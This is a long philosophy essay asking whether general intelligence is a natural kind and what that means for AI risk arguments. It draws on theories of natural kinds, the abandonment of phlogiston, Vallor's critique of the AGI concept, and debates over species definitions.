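# Is general intelligence a natural kind, and do AI risk arguments need it to be?

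## What it means to ask whether general intelligence is a natural kind

General intelligence is a supposed single capacity, or degree of breadth, that lets a person or a machine do well across very different tasks. Psychologists have argued over it for more than a century, and many AI researchers have made it their goal. It also matters in arguments about the dangers of AI, which often concern systems that nobody has built yet or abilities that nobody has tested. People who make these arguments have to infer what a system could do from what it has done. They commonly infer that the system is generally intelligent and will therefore also manage tasks outside the tests. For example, they might expect a model that writes good software, proves theorems and passes medical exams to be able to plan a military campaign or deceive a negotiator too.

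That inference depends on general intelligence being a natural kind. A natural kind is a category whose members have enough in common, for a reason, that learning about some of them supports conclusions about the rest. If general intelligence isn't one, success at software and theorems is little evidence of ability at other tasks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a general intelligence far better than the best human brains in every cognitive domain that matters. He expected it to develop new technologies, including weapons, and to be highly skilled at strategy, philosophy and persuasion. He wrote that it would "by definition" be better than people at inventing, which is right, because inventing is one of the cognitive domains his definition covers. But a definition this broad is hard to apply, because calling an actual machine superintelligent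 requires some reason to think that it excels in every domain, including inventing and persuasion. If the evidence covers only some domains, we have to infer the rest by induction, relying on a belief that abilities like these occur together.

### Working definitions

The phrase "general intelligence" has several meanings in current research. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) lists the g factor (a statistical summary of people's scores on mental tests), the capacity to achieve goals across diverse environments, and efficiency at acquiring new skills. All of these treat intelligence as a property of the system itself. The paper proposes treating it instead as an evaluation of how a system behaves in its context.

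Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The critique in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) shows that definitions differ over, for example, whether to measure present performance or speed of adaptation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and that Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. It adds that people now often use "AGI" as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system.

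A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. In *Superintelligent*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky extends the requirement to all cognitive domains, but accepts performance that is either well above every human's or impossible to improve on. The�second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

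The abstract of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* describes the danger in terms of machines that surpass human brains "in general intelligence". But according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, Bostrom also denied in 2014 that superintelligence requires "general" intelligence. If a leading statement of the risk does not need the concept, the concept may matter less than its prominence suggests.

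*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) states that there are many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it. A definition settles which systems the term applies to, but it doesn't settle whether general intelligence is a natural kind, which depends on whether those systems have anything further in common.

### What a natural kind licenses

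Gold is the stock example of a natural kind, used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*. A chemist who identifies a sample as gold can infer, without testing, that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and withstand most acids. By contrast, the category of round, green things, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Someone who learns that one of these objects is edible can't infer whether another is.

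Being artefacts doesn't prevent AI systems from belonging to a natural kind, because "natural" describes the grouping rather than its members. Elements that chemists make in a laboratory are good candidates for natural kinds. Many philosophers consider some social categories good candidates too. In many societies, for example, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, and none of these differences is part of what "unmarried" means.

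The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why the choice of category matters for induction. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Each is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if observed before some future date and blue if observed after it. The same evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these predict different colours for emeralds observed after that date. Evidence about AI can also fit more than one generalisation. If a model passes forty tests, the results fit both the claim that it does well at cognitive tasks and the claim that it does well at tasks resembling its training. These claims give different predictions for tasks unlike its training, and those are the predictions a risk argument needs.

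Psychologists face a related problem called construct validity, the question of whether a test measures what its makers intend. If someone defines intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, the test can never be wrong, but we can infer nothing else from a high score. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that breaking this circle requires independent properties that go with intelligence and that the test does not measure. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Their score is more concrete than most definitions, but on its own it has the same limit. We can use it to infer how a system will do on a task outside the test battery only if we have reason to think the battery samples something real.

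### Essences

Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. On the strictest account, essentialism, all and only the members of a kind share an intrinsic property that causes their other common features. Gold qualifies because every gold atom has 79 protons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes, atomic number is enough to tell any element from any other. Essentialism also requires sharp boundaries between kinds. If one element shaded smoothly into the next, chemists would have to choose where to draw the line, and the division would not be a natural one.

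General intelligence would meet this standard if all generally intelligent systems, human or artificial, shared one internal feature that all other systems lacked, and that feature produced reasoning, memory, planning and the rest. Few people who measure AI systems are looking for such a feature. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and deliberately assess what a system can do rather than how it does it. They build on an earlier DeepMind framework that treats intelligence as varying continuously along many dimensions, which leaves no natural place to draw a sharp line.

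On their approach, AGI looks more like a functional kind, a group of things that share an activity. Predators are an example, since jaguars, storks, rattlesnakes and people all hunt but have very different bodies. Philosophers disagree about whether functional kinds can also be natural kinds. A purely functional kind is of limited use for assessing risk because its members can perform alike without sharing weaknesses. If we know that an object is a knife, we can expect it to cut, but we can't tell how it will break, because flint and steel blades break in different ways.

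Failing the essentialist test settles little, however, because biological species fail it too. Evolution can remove almost any trait from a lineage, and no trait belongs to all and only the members of a species. Some essentialists accept that species are not natural kinds and limit natural kinds to physics and perhaps chemistry, but most philosophers of biology have looked for a looser account of natural kinds.

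### Clusters with and without a mechanism

The best-known looser account is Richard Boyd's. He treats natural kinds as "homeostatic property clusters", sets of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. No single property is necessary, and the boundaries can be vague. Most sunflowers have a large yellow head, a tall stem and broad rough leaves, partly because of common ancestry and interbreeding. A gardener who recognises a sunflower can therefore predict which soil suits it, even if the plant is stunted or pale.

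In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) describe Boyd's theory as "becoming the received view", but object that it neglects many kinds. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes two other philosophers who call it a near-consensus, though he argues that the popular version differs from Boyd's own.

For general intelligence to be a natural kind in Boyd's sense, cognitive abilities would have to occur together, and something would have to keep them together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that human intelligence meets both conditions. Brain development, memory consolidation and executive control help to maintain the cluster within a person, and schooling and shared culture help to maintain it across a population. An AI system would have to pass the familiar tests of reasoning, memory and perception, and also tests of whether those abilities hold up under stress and whether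 the system can compensate when one of them weakens. Reynolds would not credit a model with a robust ability to reason if it scored 70% on reasoning problems but, in a new session a day later, 30% on similar ones.

He proposes measuring this by testing ten abilities, changing the conditions by adding delays or removing outside tools, testing again, and correlating the two sets of scores. The average correlation over many such changes is r, and the system's profile stability is (1 + r)/2, which ranges from 0 if the profile is completely reversed to 1 if it keeps its shape. Separate indices measure whether the system retains what it has learnt across sessions and whether it corrects its own errors.

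Any such account faces a difficulty, because humans are the only uncontested members of the kind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the field as working "from a sample of one". Brain development and schooling may explain why human abilities go together, but a language model has neither. If its abilities also cluster, some other mechanism must be responsible, and that mechanism may group a different set of abilities.

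Matthew Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a kind. A thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but it will not keep a room at a steady temperature if the wiring is bad. One would also need to know that the thermostat will stay on, and adding a second mechanism to ensure this raises the same question about that mechanism. A mechanism is not necessary because natural selection can favour the extremes of a species, and so be slowly splitting it, while the species remains a good basis for prediction in medicine or conservation, where changes over a hundred thousand years don't matter.

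What matters to Slater is the stability that mechanisms were supposed to provide. He separates two sorts. A cluster has *instance stability* if a thing that has the properties tends to hang on to them. It has *cliquish stability* if finding some of the properties in a thing makes it likely that the others are there as well. His illustration is a group of friends: if three of them are at the mall, the other two are probably there too, however long they all stay. In symbols, let φ be the whole cluster and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be parts of it. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for any thing x and for many of the parts,

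p □→ ((φ₁x ⇒ φx) ∧ (φ₂x ⇒ φx) ∧ …)

Here ⇒ means "makes likely", and the box-arrow means "if p were the case, then it would be the case that". The condition must hold for every supposition p that is consistent with the laws of nature and with the links, and relevant to the people using the category. It must also hold when several such suppositions are made one on top of another.

This definition depends heavily on which changes count as relevant. Slater illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists believe that anyone of entirely Native American descent has blood type O or A, because the small band that crossed from Siberia to Alaska happened not to carry the gene variant for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed that. But that possibility doesn't matter to a doctor choosing blood for a transfusion, and the regularity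 holds under every change that could matter in an emergency room. Slater accepts the implication that some categories are natural kinds for one line of inquiry but not for another.

His distinction shows a gap in Reynolds's first index. A system that is excellent at mathematics and very poor at long-term memory, and stays that way under every change of conditions, would have a profile stability of 1, but that score would reflect only instance stability. Inferring untested abilities from tested ones requires cliquish stability, and testing for that means looking across many systems to see whether those with some abilities generally have the others.

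Slater's account is therefore easier for general intelligence to satisfy than Boyd's, since no one has to find the mechanism. Critics will reply that this makes induction too easy. Hilary Kornblith, an early supporter of Boyd, held that inductive inferences can work only if something in nature binds the properties together. Fifty reds in a row at a roulette wheel known to be fair are no reason to bet on red. Slater answers that the run of reds is fragile, so it fails his test too, and that a robust regularity supports prediction whether or not anyone can explain it.

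I think the answer works as philosophy, but it leaves a practical problem for AI.

 

If a laboratory trains all its models in much the same way, its earlier models are good evidence about whether abilities will be linked in the next one, because the links only have to survive small changes. Past correlations are weak evidence about systems that engineers will build by untried methods, because the links would have to survive large changes. Knowing the mechanism behind the links would help a great deal in forecasting those systems, and risk arguments often rely on such long-range forecasts.

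### When one word turns out to have several meanings

The word "intelligence" can cause trouble even if there is a natural kind behind it, because people may be using the word for several things at once. Taylor and Vickers (2015), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, survey twenty debates in which this has happened or may be happening, including those about acid, memory, health, species, intelligence and the term "natural kind" itself.

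Taylor and Vickers use "conceptual fragmentation" to mean the discovery that a term most people took to have a single meaning has several, none of them privileged, with different definitions serving different theoretical uses. They describe three steps that lead to it. People first look for a definition without counterexamples and fail. Even defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" fails, because that includes the Pope. People then start to judge definitions by their usefulness instead, and finally they find that more than one is useful. For example, an evolutionary definition of life suits synthetic biologists, who can watch whether the things they make evolve, but it is little help in designing a probe to look for life on another planet, because the probe will not be there long enough to detect evolution.

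Taylor and Vickers expect most scientific terms to split into several meanings, because researchers usually introduce a term when they know only a fraction of what they will later want to explain. "Boiled egg" has kept a single meaning because nobody uses it to explain anything. Anyone who thinks that a scientific term has one best meaning must therefore explain why it wouldn't split. For general intelligence, the obvious reason would be that cognitive abilities cluster. If they cluster tightly enough, a definition based on achieving goals and one based on learning new skills will pick out nearly the same systems, and the choice between them will hardly matter.

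Once a concept has fragmented, people can respond in four ways. They can carry on as before. They can keep the word but stop using it in theories. They can replace it with modified terms, as when "species" becomes "biospecies" and "ecospecies". Or they can drop it altogether, as the philosopher Edouard Machery has urged psychologists to do with "concept".

Taylor and Vickers offer two tests for when to get rid of a term. The case is stronger the more theoretical roles the term plays, since each role tends to change its meaning slightly. It is also stronger the more an argument depends on the term. The extreme examples of such dependence are questions about whether something counts as an x, such as "Is Pluto a planet?", and "Is this model AGI?" has the same form.

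Both tests depend on the debate as well as the word, so Taylor and Vickers recommend selective elimination, which means dropping a term where it causes confusion and keeping it elsewhere. For example, engineers and everyone else can still call materials "hard," but a materials scientist does better to name the property when it matters whether a material resists scratching or breaking.

Their main example is a dispute over whether classical electrodynamics, the pre-quantum theory of charges and fields, is inconsistent. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued in 2005 that it is, and Gordon Belot and others disagreed. Vickers later compared what Frisch and Belot took the theory to contain and found almost exactly the same content. The small difference made the theory inconsistent on Frisch's version and consistent on Belot's. In 2008 Frisch conceded that the inconsistency was "less telling" than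 his earlier discussions had suggested.

Taylor and Vickers argue that confusion can persist even when an author stipulates a definition and sticks to it. Frisch did this for "theory", but his critics either misread his definition or thought it wrong. Readers bring their own assumptions to a familiar word. A term with several roles would also need several definitions. To avoid confusion, the author would have to attach the right one to each use, which would make the term redundant.

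They are less convincing on the costs. They think that removing a term unnecessarily does a debate no significant harm and only shows too much caution. That may be true of "classical electrodynamics", but it is less clear for a term that might name a natural kind. If cognitive abilities do go together, "general intelligence" stands for a regularity that lets people predict untested abilities from tested ones. A list of separate abilities would leave that regularity out, so anyone who dropped the term would have to state it in another way.

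Taylor and Vickers prefer not to appeal to natural kinds. Machery, who does appeal to them, accepts that a term can fail to name a natural kind and still be worth keeping because it is useful. Taylor and Vickers add that there can be good grounds for dropping a term without showing that it fails to name a kind. Being a natural kind is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a term. General intelligence might be a real cluster with fuzzy boundaries, in which case a dispute over whether some borderline model has it could still be about how to use the word. Or it might not be a kind at all but remain a useful label for systems that can do many things.

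Phlogiston, species, concepts and emotions, and the g factor all give scientists or philosophers reason to ask one or both of these questions. In each case it matters what the concept explained, what, if anything, undermined it, what happened to the word, and what people lost by the change. The arguments for AI risk need to be read one premise at a time, because each premise that mentions intelligence requires a particular sense of the word, and the argument works only if all of those premises can use the same sense.

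## Phlogiston: a concept that chemistry dropped

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) coined the term from the Greek word for combustible. No such substance exists, and most chemists had abandoned the concept by the 1790s. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that researchers and governments should now abandon the concept of general intelligence too. The strength of her comparison depends on how similar the two cases are, and so on what phlogiston explained and why chemists stopped believing in it.

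### What phlogiston explained

A log burns down to a small heap of ash, which suggests that something has left it. According to the phlogiston theory, burning released a substance called phlogiston, and rusting was much the same process, only slower. Chemists called the powdery residue of a burnt or rusted metal its calx, and thought that a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston. They took charcoal to be rich in phlogiston because it burns away almost completely. They explained smelting as the reverse of burning, in which phlogiston passed from the charcoal into the heated ore and turned it into metal.

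The English chemist Joseph Priestley (1733–1804) also used phlogiston to explain why a candle in a closed jar goes out before its wax runs out. He held that air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and that the candle can release no more once the air in the jar is full. In August 1774 he produced the gas now called oxygen, which supported burning five times better than ordinary air, according to the Science History Institute's *Joseph Priestley*. He reasoned that a gas able to absorb so much phlogiston must contain very little to begin with, and named it "dephlogisticated air".

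The science writer Philip Ball notes that phlogiston also explained breathing, acidity and the growth of plants. The Scottish geologist James Hutton described a phlogiston cycle, in which plants take up a kind of fixed sunlight and some of it ends up underground as coal. Much of this was roughly right. Burning, rusting and breathing are related reactions, and smelting reverses what happens when a metal rusts. Ladyman (2009) argues in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism* that the theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure.

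### The weight problem

Metals get heavier when they burn. For example, 24.3 g of magnesium (a metal chemists had not yet isolated in the phlogiston era) burns to form 40.3 g of oxide. If burning only removed phlogiston from the metal, the lost phlogiston would have to weigh minus 16 g.

The French chemist Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier (1743–1794) learnt in 1772 that metals gain weight in this way. He then burned phosphorus and sulphur under an inverted glass standing in water. Both gained weight, and the volume of air in the glass shrank, which suggested that they had taken something from the air.

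According to Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, only a few defenders of phlogiston replied that it had negative weight, though popular accounts often give this as their reply. A more common reply was that a burning metal gives off phlogiston and absorbs something from the air at the same time. Weighing can't refute this. If the magnesium absorbs *a* grams and gives off *p* grams, the scales show only that *a* − *p* = 16, which is true if *a* is 16 and *p* is 0, but also if *a* is 17 and *p* is 1.

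The red calx of mercury was harder to explain, because it turns back into metal when heated without charcoal, the usual source of phlogiston. Priestley at first thought the calx drew phlogiston out of the air in the vessel and left dephlogisticated air behind. Lavoisier thought the gas came out of the calx, which also explained why the calx lost weight.

### Lavoisier's replacement

Lavoisier kept the links between burning, rusting and smelting but reversed the direction of each. As Priestley described it when comparing the two theories, Lavoisier's theory treats metals as simple substances that turn into calxes by absorbing "pure air". The extra 16 g in the magnesium oxide is therefore the weight of the absorbed oxygen. Iron rusts by combining with oxygen, charcoal takes oxygen away from ore, and a candle in a jar goes out when too little oxygen remains.

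In 1783 Priestley did an experiment that seemed to prove Lavoisier wrong. He heated lead calx in "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which he believed was phlogiston. The calx turned into lead and the gas disappeared, as he had predicted. Lavoisier found an answer in the work of Henry Cavendish, who had exploded hydrogen with oxygen and obtained water. Chemists had treated water as an element, but Lavoisier proposed that it was a compound of the two gases. Oxygen from the lead calx must have combined with the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had missed this water because his apparatus stood over water, but he found it when he repeated the experiment over mercury.

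*Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) describes a public demonstration in 1785 in which Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings. On his account, the iron kept the oxygen, the hydrogen came out at the far end, and the weights added up. He reported that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.888, so he gave far more decimal places than his measurement justified, but the demonstration convinced many of the chemists who saw it.

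The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan had perhaps the most fully developed phlogiston theory of the late 1780s. He claimed that hydrogen and oxygen form water at high temperatures and "fixed air", or carbon dioxide, at low ones. He abandoned the theory in 1791 because he knew of no clear experiment in which the two gases had formed fixed air.

Lavoisier made serious mistakes too. He chose the name "oxygen", meaning acid-former, because he thought all acids contained it, but hydrochloric acid doesn't. He attributed the heat of a fire to caloric, a fluid that he thought oxygen gas released as it combined with the fuel. Gunpowder was a problem for this view because it burns without oxygen gas. Caloric was as unobservable as phlogiston, and scientists later dropped it as well.

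### Whether chemists gave it up too early

Chang thinks the evidence at the time did not settle the matter. By 1784 Cavendish had a version of the phlogiston theory that explained the new results. He took hydrogen to be water with phlogiston added and oxygen to be water with phlogiston removed, so combining them would make plain water. The theory also explained the gun barrel, since the iron could give its phlogiston to the steam and turn it into hydrogen. Cavendish judged that phlogiston explained all the phenomena "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. Chang also lists two dozen chemists and other men of science who resisted Lavoisier's system or did not take a side.

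Kusch replies that three of them had died by 1786, and that a list of names means little without a total. He cites the historian Carleton Perrin's count of French authors, which found that 45 had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, another 24 did so in the 1790s, and only six continued to resist.

Chang went further in a 2012 book, arguing that if chemists had kept phlogiston, they would have made faster progress on energy and discovered the electron sooner. Kusch objects that this requires phlogiston to be a weightless fluid, whereas Kirwan and, in his early work, Cavendish identified it with a gas they could weigh. Moreover, Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his research better.

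Kusch has the stronger argument about electrons, but chemists did lose an explanation when they dropped phlogiston. A new theory can be much better overall and still fail to explain something the old one did. The idea that all metals contain phlogiston helped to explain why they are all shiny and easy to bend. Lavoisier made each metal a separate element and had no explanation for the resemblance. It took more than a century for physicists to trace it to electrons that move freely through the metal.

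### Nothing, or several things

Priestley collected a gas he called "dephlogisticated air", tested it and found it easy to breathe. It is hard to deny that he was talking about oxygen, even though the name seems to refer to nothing if there is no phlogiston.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher deals with this by looking at each use of a term separately. He argued for this approach in 1978, using Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" as his case study, and set out the general theory in *Genes* (Kitcher 1982). A term has a "reference potential", the range of ways a community fixes what the term refers to. Scientists may intend to refer to whatever their colleagues refer to, to a natural kind, or to whatever fits a description they can give. These intentions usually agree but sometimes conflict. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he wrote about the dephlogisticated air in his jar, but to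 nothing when he meant "what is left of air once the phlogiston has gone".

The way chemists wrote to each other gives this view some support. *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements* (2018) reports that "dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly into rival names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" had no equivalent in Lavoisier's vocabulary. But it is hard to tell which intention lies behind a given use. Priestley thought that the gas in the jar and the air without phlogiston were the same thing, so he had no reason to choose between them.

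Some terms have the opposite problem and refer to more than one thing. "Jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A jeweller who learns this can replace "jade" with the name of the right mineral in any true description of a particular bracelet without making it false.

Nobody can match phlogiston to anything in modern chemistry. The gas that disappeared in Priestley's 1783 experiment was hydrogen, but magnesium burns and contains no hydrogen. Burning magnesium gives up electrons, but they pass to the oxygen and stay in the oxide. A fire gives off energy, but energy doesn't fill a closed jar and put out the candle inside. Each candidate does a small part of what phlogiston was supposed to do, but none is a substance that escapes from everything that burns.

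A word can also have several meanings, most of which refer to nothing. Kusch points out that chemists in different countries meant different things by "phlogiston". Some French chemists linked it to sulphur and heat, and some British ones to hydrogen. Whether to split an ambiguous term or drop it therefore depends on whether each of its meanings refers to anything real.

### Vallor's comparison

In a post on 2 October 2025, Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, compared general intelligence to phlogiston and to the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light waves. She called general intelligence an "outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real" (quoted in 4gravitons, *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*) and added that a richer scientific framework can explain anything the concept explained. She spoke the same day at an event at the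 Royal Society in London, which Hawes (2026) describes in *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test*.

In a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, she went further and urged scientists to help delegitimise the concept in research and policy. She wants people to ask which "cluster of intelligent capabilities" they and the planet need and don't already have, instead of asking when AGI will arrive.

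The comparison with phlogiston requires a successor theory, and so far there isn't an obvious one. Lavoisier could explain fire, rust and smelting, and also the changes in weight. People use general intelligence to explain, among other things, why someone who is good at one kind of mental work is often good at others. Vallor would replace it with a range of separate capabilities. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* describes a similar proposal, published in *Science*, to judge whether an AI system's profile of strengths and weaknesses suits a particular role. A profile describes a system better than a single score does, and it may be all that an employer needs. But like any list of separate abilities, it doesn't explain why some of them occur together. The 4gravitons post, which is very sympathetic to Vallor's view, breaks intelligence down further into components such as memory, processing speed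 and quality of data. These aren't yet a theory, but they might form part of an explanation, since more memory or better data can help with many tasks at once.

It is also unclear whether Vallor thinks that general intelligence doesn't exist, like phlogiston, or that it is several things, like jade. Her post suggests the first view. But in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes human intelligence as "a rich suite of capabilities", and she assumes in her Santa Fe question that intelligent capabilities exist. Both fit the second view better.

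Whether general intelligence is like phlogiston depends on what the term means. It could mean an inner quantity that a system has more or less of, and that produces its success at every task. If no such quantity exists, the term refers to nothing, just as "phlogiston" does. It could also mean only that a system does well across a wide range of tasks. That breadth is observable, and it would be real even if twenty unrelated mechanisms produced it. Intelligence involves many capabilities, which is some evidence against the inner quantity but none against breadth. Even so, those capabilities could still share a cause.

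Vallor has another reason for keeping the term out of policy. At the Royal Society, as malm reports in *75 Years of the Turing Test*, she complained that AGI is always in the future, which lets people ignore the harm that AI does now. This objection would stand even if general intelligence were a natural kind. The machines could also be dangerous even if the concept were empty, just as fires were no safer after chemists gave up phlogiston.

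### AGI as a kind of product

4gravitons accepts that general intelligence may be a mirage as a scientific goal but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product, as a word processor does. "Word processor" is not a scientific category. Typewriters already did some word processing, and people are still paid to write. Yet everyone knows roughly what a word processor is, and the technology transformed the work of a 1960s secretary without taking over all of it. AGI could similarly be a machine that handles enough intellectual tasks well enough that employers use it instead of hiring people.

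This is a good answer to the claim that AGI must be impossible because general intelligence is not a scientific kind. It also suits forecasts about jobs, which depend on what employers will buy. It is less useful for predicting other abilities. Buyers can expect a word processor to check spelling because manufacturers know that customers want that, but customer demand gives no similar reason to expect that a machine sold for office work could plan a military campaign. The post itself warns against extrapolating general intelligence to any future machine, and says that this limits what "superintelligence" could look like.

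AI products will have some dangerous abilities because customers pay for them. A company will pay for a system that finds flaws in its code so that it can fix them, and an attacker can use the same ability to break in. Predicting this danger requires some knowledge of the market and of computer security, but not a theory of general intelligence.

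## Species: a concept that was split while the word stayed

Chemists could drop the word "phlogiston" once they stopped believing in the substance, but biologists can't drop "species", because they agree that tigers and Douglas firs are real groups of organisms. They disagree about what makes such a group a species, rather than a variety within one or a genus containing several. Ereshefsky, in *Revisiting the conceptual basis of species*, cites a count of 24 definitions in current biology. The best known are of three kinds, which sort organisms by interbreeding, ancestry or way of life.

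Naturalists in Charles Darwin's day also disagreed about what a species is. *Mystery of Mysteries* (Ereshefsky 2011) quotes an 1856 letter in which Darwin found it "really laughable" how much their ideas differed. Some relied on resemblance, which others ignored, and some treated the sterility of hybrids as an unfailing test, which others thought worthless. Darwin thought they were "trying to define the indefinable". In his view, natural selection produced varieties and species in the same way, so any line between them was a matter of convenience.

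### Breeding, ancestry and way of life

The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that interbreed with one another and not with outsiders. This definition helps explain why members of a species stay similar and evolve together. A useful new trait can spread through a whole population by mating, but not to groups it doesn't mate with.

Under Mayr's definition, bacteria form no species, because they reproduce by dividing, without a mate. This is a large exception, since many biologists think most life is asexual. The definition is also hard to apply to fossils, which rarely preserve evidence of mating. Microbiologists have used a different rule, which puts two organisms in the same species if their DNA overlaps by 70%. Garnett and Christidis (2007), in *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, point out that this rule would put humans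 and chimpanzees in one species.

Phylogenetic definitions identify species by ancestry. Joel Cracraft defines a species as the smallest population that shares a common ancestor and that biologists can tell apart from others. This suits researchers reconstructing the tree of life, and it works for organisms that never mate. But it divides populations too finely. One consistent difference can be enough, so the birds on one island might count as a species because of a stripe on the wing, even if they would breed freely with the birds on the next. Garnett and Christidis say these species are in practice almost the same as Mayr's subspecies.

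Some phylogenetic definitions also require a species to include all the descendants of its common ancestor. Odenbaugh explains in *Threading the Needle* that brown bears fail this test because polar bears also descend from the common ancestor of living brown bears.

The ecological concept, which Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976, defines a species as a lineage with its own niche, or roughly its own way of living in its environment. It is useful for studying which pressures keep a group distinct, and for telling apart microbes that live differently even when the genes biologists usually compare look the same. It works poorly for two populations that live in the same way but have been separated for so long that they can no longer interbreed, since Van Valen would count them as one species where Mayr would count two.

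Odenbaugh retells an example from a 1992 paper by Ereshefsky that shows how much the three species concepts can differ. Suppose that A, B and C are the smallest branches in their part of the tree of life. A and B interbreed, while C is asexual. B and C share a niche, and A has its own. Under the phylogenetic concept, there are three species. Under the ecological concept, there are two, with B and C together and A alone. Under the interbreeding concept, there is one, made up of A and B, and C belongs to no species. Biologists could agree on all these facts and still count different numbers of species, so further fieldwork wouldn't settle the count.

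### What the choice does to a count

In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under both a phylogenetic concept and another species concept. The phylogenetic surveys found 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges.

If 100 species are split into 148 and the number of animals stays the same, the average population falls to about 68% of its former size (100/148). The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, a catalogue of extinction risk, and its grounds for calling a species threatened include a small population and a small range. A change of definition can therefore lengthen the list of threatened species even when the number of animals hasn't changed, which critics call "taxonomic inflation".

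The giraffe shows how a split changes such a list, although this split came from new evidence rather than a new definition. IUCN treated giraffes as one species with nine subspecies until August 2025, when it recognised four species after its specialists reviewed studies of giraffe genes, anatomy and distribution. The New York Times (2025) reported that conservation biologists would now assess each species separately, and that preliminary data suggested three of the four were threatened.

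Garnett and Christidis read international conventions and the conservation laws of a range of countries, and found that an animal's legal protection mostly doesn't depend on which species concept biologists choose. Most of the texts don't adopt a particular definition of species, and most explicitly cover subspecies and populations as well. The US Endangered Species Act, for instance, defines "species" to include any subspecies of fish or wildlife and distinct populations of vertebrates. The northern spotted owl is a subspecies, and its protection severely disrupted the timber industry of the north-western United States. In Australia, a third of the money for threatened birds between 1992 and 1999 went to subspecies whose species as a whole was not threatened.

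The rank matters more in poorer countries, where often nobody has assessed the subspecies and the Red List is the main guide to what needs help. Other researchers had alleged that taxonomists split the albatrosses into more species to get them protected. Garnett and Christidis reply that, if so, the split was unnecessary, because the laws would have covered the birds anyway. But they fear that governments will stop funding conservation if they suspect biologists of multiplying species to attract money.

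### Ereshefsky's change of mind

In 1992 Ereshefsky argued that several species concepts were correct at once, a view known as species pluralism. One objection was that an ambiguous word would confuse biologists. He agreed, and proposed that they stop using "species" on its own and write "biospecies", "ecospecies" or "phylospecies".

In 1998 he went further and argued that the category of species does not exist in nature. The groups that biologists call species, such as tigers, may well exist, but they may have nothing distinctive in common that makes them all species.

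*Mystery of Mysteries* sets a fairly low standard for a real category: most members should share a feature that helps to explain them and distinguishes them from other things. Species still don't meet it, according to the paper. Interbreeding doesn't explain most species if most life is asexual. All species are lineages of populations linked by descent, but this doesn't distinguish them from genera, which are all such lineages too.

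The biologist Kevin de Queiroz has tried to save the category by arguing that all the rival concepts treat a species as a separately evolving lineage and differ only over the evidence that one lineage has become two. *Mystery of Mysteries* replies that nobody can tell whether a lineage has divided without looking at breeding, ancestry or niche, which can lead to different answers. Moreover, a biologist who denies that asexual organisms form species isn't making a point about evidence. The reply seems right, and it applies to some definitions of general intelligence too. Most people could accept "the capacity to achieve goals across diverse environments" as a definition, but they may disagree again once they have to specify the goals and environments.

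Ereshefsky gradually gave up his campaign against the word. In a passage from his 2000 book, quoted by Odenbaugh, he already called "species" too entrenched to remove in the near future and asked biologists to use it carefully in technical discussions. By 2010 he was openly arguing for keeping it. Students learn the word in their first biology lessons, and field guides and laws use it. *Mystery of Mysteries* compares it to the QWERTY keyboard, which is not the most efficient arrangement but would be hard to replace and does no serious harm. The paper also considers whether biologists should leave "species" to historians, as chemists do with "phlogiston", and answers that practical considerations count for a lot in naming organisms.

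Throughout this change he still held that the species category is not real. He came to think that the word "species" could be useful without naming a real category, as it had been for Darwin, who used it for whatever groups naturalists commonly called species. Darwin therefore did not have to reform biologists' language at the same time as their theory.

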